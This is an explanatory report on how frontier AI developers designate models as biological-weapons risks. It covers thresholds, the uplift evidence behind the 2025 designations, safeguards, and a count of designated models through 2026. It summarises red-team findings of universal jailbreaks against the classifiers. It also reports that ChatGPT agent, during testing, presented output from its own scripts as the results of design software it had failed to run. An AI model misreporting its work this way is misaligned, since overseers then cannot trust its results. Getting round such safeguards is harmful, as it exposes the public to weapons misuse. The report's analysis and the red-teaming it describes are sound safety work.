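# Designation inflation: do biological-risk designations still distinguish frontier AI models?

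## What does it mean to designate a model as a biological risk?

A biological-risk designation is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its models may be able to help people make weapons, or is getting close to that point. The relevant developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. All three train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment. Each has published a safety framework in which it promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. A developer designates a model when it announces that the model has reached the threshold, that it is treating the model as if it had, or that the model has set off an alert at some lower level. All three companies made such an announcement between May and August 2025, and none claimed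 to have shown that its model had reached the threshold.

The term "biological" is a slight simplification. Anthropic and Google each group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in their thresholds, while OpenAI groups only biological and chemical weapons. Biological weapons are the main concern, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes biological tests and applies their results to chemical risk too, because biological threats could be more severe.

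### Thresholds and uplift

Strong safeguards are expensive and can inconvenience users. A classifier (a second model that screens what users send and what the main model answers) needs extra computing power and sometimes blocks a legitimate request, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges. Guarding a model's weights, the stored numbers from which anyone could run a copy, also takes staff. Anthropic expected in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that adequate security would occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Applying all these safeguards to every model would waste much of the effort, but waiting for an attack before adding them would be too late. A company therefore decides in advance what level of ability would call for more protection, tests new models against that level, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches it.

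Anthropic pairs each threshold with a set of required safeguards. For CBRN-3, its first weapons threshold, these are the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which address misuse by users and theft of the weights by non-state attackers. OpenAI has two thresholds for biology: High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "Critical Capability Levels" by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so.

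These promises have an escape clause. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to relax their safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without comparable protections. (OpenAI would have to announce the change and stay stricter than the other developer.)

The tests are meant to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. The size of the uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a beginner completes a laboratory task 10 times in 100 with a search engine and 30 times in 100 with a new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. But if the same beginner would succeed 28 times in 100 with last year's free chatbot, the same model's uplift over that chatbot is 2 points.

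All three companies chose baselines that exclude recent AI, so they measure how much risk AI in general has added. That may be much more than the risk one more model adds when several similar models already exist. Anthropic says explicitly that it wants to measure risk relative to the world of 2023, and acknowledges that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

### The 2025 definitions

The table gives the definitions in force in mid-2025. Anthropic has since introduced thresholds named CB-1 and CB-2, and Google has redefined its level. The table's baseline for Google comes from a footnote in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the safety document for a reasoning model that Google released that August.

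| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor helped | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An expert; or nobody, where the model does the work itself | A low-resourced actor |
| Kind of help | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Meaningful assistance that the person could not otherwise have had | Enabling the expert to develop a new threat; or completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle through connected tools | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols (procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) |
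| Harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Known biological or chemical threats, and so more frequent attacks by non-state actors | A highly dangerous novel agent, with possibly millions of deaths; or, where the model works alone, any regulated or novel biological threat | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023, for someone with funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None in the definition itself | No use of generative AI |

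Anthropic's CBRN-3, OpenAI's High and Google's CBRN Uplift Level 1 cover roughly the same risk, that a model will help someone carry out an attack they could not manage alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI mean someone who lacks skill, while Google means someone who lacks resources. Anthropic even assumes that the attacker has money. A trained biologist with no budget might well count under Google's wording but would not under Anthropic's.

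The summary of Anthropic's policy refers to helping people create or obtain *and* deploy weapons, while the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that helped a great deal with only one stage would meet the appendix's wording, but arguably not the summary's.

None of the definitions quantifies how much help a model must give. They use words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", which leave the amount to judgement. OpenAI defines severe harm in figures (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), but these describe the size of the catastrophe, not how much the model adds to someone's ability to cause it. Anthropic says it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and keeps a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind describes its levels as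 conservative and says it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

The Critical threshold is much higher than the rest. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI commits to halting development of a Critical model until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, CBRN-4, covers models that could give a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists roughly the capabilities of a world-class state weapons programme. The designations made in 2025 all concern the lower tier.

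### Met, not ruled out, or close

A designation is confirmed when the developer says the model meets the threshold. The developer is then claiming to have enough evidence that the model can do what the definition describes.

A developer that says it has not ruled out that a model has reached the threshold is making a weaker claim, about the limits of its own evidence. Anthropic's policy is designed to produce this kind of precautionary designation. Unless the company can show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it acts as though the model had passed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the trigger is either that the model has reached the threshold or that the company has not yet established that it is far enough away. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic says there may be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold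 but the company still cannot exclude the risk to its own satisfaction.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025 and kept the option of withdrawing the extra protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. OpenAI was still using this formula in August 2026, when it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, this time for cyberattacks.

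An alert instead concerns the near future. Google sets an alert threshold on what it calls early warning evaluations, to flag that a model may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. A model can have both an alert and a precautionary designation. In the Deep Think card, for example, Google DeepMind reports that the model has reached the alert threshold and that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the Critical Capability Level.

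A small change in the evidence can change what a developer announces. Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice proxy test, a harmless test used to estimate a dangerous ability that nobody can test directly. Experts who read its longer answers find it helpful with some stages of the work and unreliable on others. The developer also runs a trial in which 40 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, and 9 of the 20 who have the model finish it, compared with 6 of the 20 who have only the internet. That is an uplift of 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +45, so the model could be hindering beginners or helping them a great deal.

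Suppose that everyone agrees to call an uplift of 20 points "significant". The results still support any of these announcements:

- A developer that trusts its experts over the small trial, and reads the definition as covering help with any single stage, says that the model meets the threshold.
- A developer that relies on the trial cannot say that the uplift reaches 20 points (the best estimate is 15) or that it falls short (the interval goes up to 45). It says that it has not ruled the threshold out.
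- A developer that earlier set its alert at 75% on the multiple-choice test says that the model has triggered the alert and that more study will follow.

A developer that designates only on positive proof could look at the same numbers and announce nothing. The frameworks leave a lot of room for such differences. OpenAI, for instance, sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but makes the final decision by what it calls holistic judgment of all the evidence.

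News headlines can make a precautionary designation look like a confirmed one. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), published in *Fortune*, says the High classification means the model can give novices meaningful assistance. It later reports that Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had no definitive evidence of this. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also has an unqualified headline, but its text says the model "might" raise the risk.

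### The model and the product

A designation describes a version of the model that the public can't use. Developers test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, since a model that refused every question would look harmless even if it had those abilities. Anthropic tests versions without safety training because it assumes that attackers may find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or steal the weights. OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" variant of the ChatGPT agent for its tests, and Google DeepMind tested the capabilities of Deep Think without the mitigations that it later released with the model. In remarks that Nolan quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI likewise warned that an "unmitigated" version of the ChatGPT agent could narrow the gap between novice and expert.

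Residual risk is the risk that a released product poses with its safeguards on. It can be small even when the model's ability is large. If we take the imaginary model's 15 points of uplift at face value, and its safeguards stop 19 of every 20 people who try to misuse it, the product adds an average of 0.75 points across everyone who tries. That figure is probably too low, because the people who get through are likely to be among the more capable. A weaker model with 5 points of uplift, no designation and no safeguards adds 5. So designated models are not necessarily the most dangerous products, and they could even be less dangerous than undesignated ones.

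The comparison changes if the weights get out, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards by further training. The model's raw ability is then what matters. Anthropic notes that passing the safeguard tests might be difficult or impossible for a model whose developer released the weights. This is a good reason to attach designations to the model and not to the product. Raw ability is not enough for an attack, though. Google DeepMind points out that an attacker would also need specialised skills and restricted tools and materials, and would often fail.

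### Red lines and designation inflation

In AI policy, a red line is an agreed prohibition on an AI behaviour, use or system that is meant to carry consequences if breached. Anyone drafting one for biological weapons has to specify which systems it prohibits. The companies' thresholds are a tempting place to start because three rivals have worded them in broadly similar terms, and the companies already test their models against them and publish results. Anthropic has said it hopes its policy will inform regulators about possible best practices.

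Borrowing the thresholds makes sense only if a designation identifies the systems that a drafter would want to prohibit. Designation inflation occurs when a designation spreads to more models but the danger it is supposed to mark does not spread to match. A rising count alone does not establish inflation, because an accurate system would also designate more models if models had become more dangerous.

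Something similar has happened before on a small scale. OpenAI's original 2023 framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company dropped Low and Medium in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that every decent model would by then be at least Medium. It still presented the change as a loss, because the lower levels had helped people think about how capable different models were.

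People ask whether High and its counterparts at Anthropic and Google still help anyone tell which models are dangerous, and whether an international red line could be based on these designations. They usually assume that most frontier models now carry one, an assumption that should be checked with a count before it is debated.

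## What did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide in 2025, and on what evidence?

The three designations of 2025 came within about ten weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. Each company described its tests when it released the model, so we can compare its announcement with its findings.

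### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline that had covered all its earlier models. In the system card, the safety document for the two models, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold but could not clearly rule that out. It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

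Anthropic decided this before it had the full results. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved on some biological proxy tests but was still far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice. After that release, according to Anthropic's report on activating the safeguards, the company decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted to have the safeguards running before it needed them and to start finding their faults. Anthropic would therefore probably have applied ASL-3 unless the results had clearly shown it was unnecessary.

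The test closest to the threshold's wording was an uplift trial. Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, but every participant made critical errors.

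Anthropic expresses the uplift as a ratio of the two scores, which was 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Although 2.53 is in the acceptable range, Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out, which seems right for groups this small. It gives the control group's score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 12%, the same 63% would be an uplift of more than 5, and if it were 38%, the uplift would be under 1.7. The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it doesn't establish whether the true ratio was above or below either 2.8 or 5.

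The upper line has a problem of its own. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by a research organisation, points out that five times the control group's score would be 125%. Unless scores can go above 100%, no model could have reached it. (Anthropic gives an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, a group starting from 25% could not reach it either.)

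The trial was one of several tests for the ASL-3 decision. The table compares the three Claude models on the main tests. It gives a result in words where Anthropic published no figure.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
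| Long virology task 2 | As for task 1 | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Below Opus 4 on three | Nearing human level | Human level on three |

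Opus 4 gave the clearest cause for concern on the first long virology task, where it scored above the threshold that Anthropic says indicates ASL-3. In these tasks, a model works through a complex process from end to end, including molecular design and laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 came from the design part, so the score is weaker evidence of whether the model could help a beginner complete the practical work.

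Some other tests didn't separate the models. All three beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, the biosecurity group SecureBio's set of hard questions about virology laboratory work, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic regards the human grading as unreliable. The case that Opus 4 was a clear step up therefore rests mainly on the trial, the long tasks and outside experts' assessments.

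Sonnet 4 scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on both long tasks, a range in which Anthropic says more evaluation is needed. Its uplift of 1.70 was measured on an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. A more cautious developer could have designated Sonnet 4 too.

Outside experts strongly influenced the decision. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, though both new models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic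 did not publish their findings in the card.

Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and that it had only a probabilistic model for estimating real-world uplift from uplift in a test. It described text-based trials as substantially weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials and persistence. It had funded longer studies of laboratory skills to reduce these uncertainties.

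### What ASL-3 changed

Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information in real time, at first only about biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards across many questions. Anthropic reasons that an attacker would need help over a long period, so one leaked fact matters much less than a method that keeps working. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards, and a bug bounty programme pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks. Vetted organisations can apply for exemptions.

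These safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology prompts from its standard test of harmful requests. But that test uses simple, single questions, and a determined attacker would try harder. Anthropic had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks through its bug bounty and other testing, and says it identified ways to fix them.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the model weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would then need a long time to copy them out and might be caught in the meantime. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

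Anthropic had kept the option of removing or adjusting the protections after further study. It also warned that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer as models get closer to it.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. It belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence, but for a quite different reason from Anthropic's.

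OpenAI said its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the agent was an incremental improvement on them. Recent gains might each look minor, but together they could take a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60 on a test that is accurate to within about 5 points, and successive models score 50, 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each gain is within the test's margin of error, so a developer that only asks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last will not notice when one crosses the threshold.

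This is a good argument against judging a model only by comparison with its predecessor, but we can't use it to determine which model crossed the line. The same reasoning could have supported designating o3, or waiting for the model after the agent. To know that the designation should start with the agent, OpenAI would have needed to know how close to the line "on the cusp" was, and its test results don't show that.

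The agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than any other model tested but fell short of the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%). OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 on this test, which would have put it just above the median expert, but o3's score fell after OpenAI did more to remove contamination, where a model finds the answers online instead of working them out. On a third test, about practical knowledge that people rarely write down, every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%), but none beat the consensus (80%).

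The best evidence of improvement came from SecureBio, where eight staff members tested the agent without its refusal training. They found it roughly as good as o3 on most work but better where it could gather and combine many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. At o3's average rate of 15% per question, the agent would have got four or more right about one time in 20, so the gain is probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and where thorough searching should help. A browsing agent should do particularly well on such questions, so the result is little evidence of improvement in biology generally.

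Partway through testing, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and its scores on two other SecureBio tests dropped below o3's. In another task, it failed to run a piece of biological design software, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the software's results.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with an unrestricted version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and saw substantial potential for uplift. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users, in their view, would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. These findings fit poorly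 with the High designation, because its threshold is about novices and the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more training, though they also worried about a resourceful novice who persisted.

OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices, but it tested the product with safeguards on. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about making two dangerous biological agents, with or without the AI agent's help. The average score with help was 50.5%, compared with 44.7% without it, on one quiz, and 36.9%, compared with 37.8%, on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. More importantly, the results don't show whether the underlying model meets the definition of High, because the safeguards may have blocked the help that would have mattered.

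### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to keep its answers on risky dual-use biology general. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss less dangerous material. The company can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

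Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs tried to break an early version of these defences. They and the other testers found plenty to fix:

- The sixteen made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.
- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven.
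- FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the defences rely heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover another universal jailbreak after the launch. It considered the remaining risk small enough because such attacks are hard to find and it expected to spot and fix them quickly. The government testers had a different role here than with Opus 4. OpenAI describes their work on the agent as testing the safeguards, so that work is not evidence about whether the agent warranted the High designation.

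### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind ran a full set of tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. The company concluded that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and stages, to reach the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It did not determine whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level itself, and its summary table lists that result as "more evaluation needed".

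Deep Think beat the next best Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark in its model card. Google DeepMind uses such questions because a model that fails them is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. It gives high scores little weight, since a model that passes may still lack other things an attack requires. Experts who graded longer answers found them more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but the model did not consistently get the experts through all the difficult steps.

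Google DeepMind says it based the alert primarily on a more intensive exercise, together with the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios from the point of view of an attacker with few resources. Google DeepMind then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the model would save. They estimated substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

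The card gives no figures for these estimates, so a reader can't tell whether "substantial" meant a 10% improvement or a tenfold one. The experts also disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. That baseline matters because doubling a 1% chance adds one percentage point, while doubling a 20% chance adds 20. Google DeepMind understandably withheld details of the scenarios, but it could probably have published a range for the estimated uplift without helping anyone build a weapon.

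Outside groups tested the model using their own methods, and their results were still interim at launch. They found better planning and some specific, usable technical help, but also errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors are a serious obstacle for a beginner, who might follow a wrong instruction without realising it.

Google DeepMind put safeguards in place without waiting for a final answer. It limited how much people could use the model, blocked dangerous responses, reviewed usage afterwards with automated systems and human specialists, and could disable abusive accounts. Before the launch, its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument that the measures are adequate. Its protection of model weights already met the level its framework required for CBRN Uplift Level 1, so it reported no new security measures comparable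 to Anthropic's.

It promised further study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level.

### Praise and criticism

Much of the praise was for acting before the evidence was conclusive. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran called such precaution essential and described OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers. Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, still wanted to see how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch misuse. Nolan quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards, even though he couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

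Epoch AI was much less impressed by the evidence, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified. It analysed Opus 4 and the models other developers had released by then, and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It argued that low scores on the usual tests would be reassuring, but that high scores are ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. Models were getting high scores by then, so Epoch AI agreed that nobody could rule out ASL-3 capability in Opus 4.

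The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because Anthropic did not publish the trial's grading rubric or explain where its cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 came from. Epoch AI doubts that fear of helping attackers explains all such omissions. Readers mostly have to trust a company that might have a commercial reason to understate the danger. Even so, Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and credited Anthropic with giving more detail about each. Anthropic also got more criticism of its trial partly because it had published one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic, among seven developers, with a human uplift trial.

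A more basic objection from sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons is that text-based tests miss the physical bottlenecks. People learn some laboratory skills only by practising them, and well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI accepts that existing tests barely address these obstacles, but it suspects that sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill and notes that many people already have access to laboratories. On this evidence, the objection is a good reason to doubt a confirmed designation. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a precautionary one, because it doesn't show that the obstacles would stop every attacker.

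Another criticism was that Anthropic had changed its promises. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the company's first policy, in 2023, had committed it to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force when it released Opus 4 included capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations the original commitment called for. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its board had to approve any changes. It had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from its list of policy versions. A commenter on the article said Anthropic had also weakened its security requirements about a week before the release.

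Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the 2023 promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3. If the promise was due when a model reached ASL-3, the precautionary designation leaves it unclear whether the deadline had arrived. Either way, as Lovely argued more broadly, the commitments were voluntary, Anthropic judged its own compliance, and it could rewrite the terms through a process it had designed.

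### Three different claims

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made different claims about their models' biological risks, for different reasons. Anthropic pointed to a clear jump over its previous model. OpenAI argued that small gains had been adding up without any clear jump. Google relied mostly on expert judgement and announced an alert below the level that its framework treats as critical.

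| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status claimed | Threshold not ruled out | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Alert threshold reached; Critical Capability Level undetermined |
| Main reason | Clear improvement over Sonnet 3.7 | Small gains accumulating over several models | Experts saw substantial uplift in some stages |
| Test with human participants | Planning trial with safeguards off; uplift of 2.53 | Novice quizzes with safeguards on; no large effect | None reported; experts estimated the uplift |
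| Main weakness of the evidence | Small groups and an unpublished rubric | Mixed scores, and most benefit to people with laboratory experience | No figures for the estimated uplift |
| Possible revision | Might remove or adjust ASL-3 protections | No plan announced in the system card | Further study promised |

None of the companies set a deadline for settling the question. Anthropic and Google had both kept the option of lowering a designation, but they could also release their next models before they finished studying these.

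## How many frontier models have been designated since?

Google finished the study it had promised and reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) that Deep Think had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, had not even triggered the alert. OpenAI, by contrast, extended its High designation from its most capable models to its cheapest. Anthropic extended its own designation from large models to mid-sized ones, but not to its small model. Most other developers make no such statements. Whether "most frontier models" are designated therefore depends heavily on whose models count as frontier.

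### The count

The count below has one entry per underlying model. A new mode or restricted edition of the same weights doesn't get its own entry, because that would count the same abilities twice. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computation running in parallel. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology edition for approved organisations, uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The earlier GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has its own entry because OpenAI gave it additional training in biology. Updates released under an existing name don't get separate entries.

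A model counts as designated if its developer said it met a threshold, treated it as if it did, could not rule out that it did, or reported an alert. It stops counting if the developer withdraws the statement. An Anthropic model counts if it was released under ASL-3.

| Released | Developer | Model | Designated? | Developer's position | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | No | No statement | Yes |
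| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Not ruled out; ASL-3 | No |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Below threshold; ASL-2 | No |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Aug 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Withdrawn | Alert, not ruled out; later "not met" | No |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | No | High not reached | Yes |
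| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | ASL-3 | No |
| Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | ASL-3 | No |
| Sep 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | No | No statement | No |
| Oct 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | ASL-2 | No |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | No | Alert not reached | No |
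| Nov 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 | No | No threshold statement | No |
| Nov 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No statement | Yes |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | ASL-3 | No |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | No statement | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | No | No statement | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | Treated as High | No |
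| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | ASL-3 | No |
| Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Level not reached | No |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Instant | No | Not treated as High | No |
| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Apr 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | Yes | Treated as High | No |
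| Jun 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Yes | "Met"; also treated as High | No |
| Jun 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | "Reaches"; also "precautionarily treated" | No |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, Luna | Yes | Treated as High | No |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, Sol | Yes | "Meet" the High threshold | No |

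The table leaves out some recent models whose biological status is unsettled. These include GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in September and October 2026. They also include Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* presents as current rivals to GPT-6.2. The share of frontier models with a designation in late 2026 can therefore only be given as a range.

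### OpenAI's smaller models

Three weeks after OpenAI first treated ChatGPT agent as High, it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, and it continued to do so for its main reasoning models up to GPT-5.5. Its Instant models, which answer faster and reason less, stayed undesignated until 5 May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the company's first Instant model to be treated as High in biology and chemistry.

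The test results for GPT-5.5 Instant make this look like a close call:

- On TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about faults in unpublished laboratory protocols, it scored below the expert baseline of 36.4% and below every model OpenAI compared it with.
- On open-ended questions about published protocols, it fell short of the experts' 54%, as all the other models did.
- On questions about practical knowledge that people rarely write down, it just passed the 80% baseline if refusals count as correct answers. Otherwise it fell below.
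- On SecureBio's virology questions, it beat the median expert's 22.1%. This was the only baseline it passed without an adjustment.

OpenAI explains its parallel designation for cyberattacks by saying that the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which readers can check. For biology, it lists the scores but doesn't explain how they led to a High designation.

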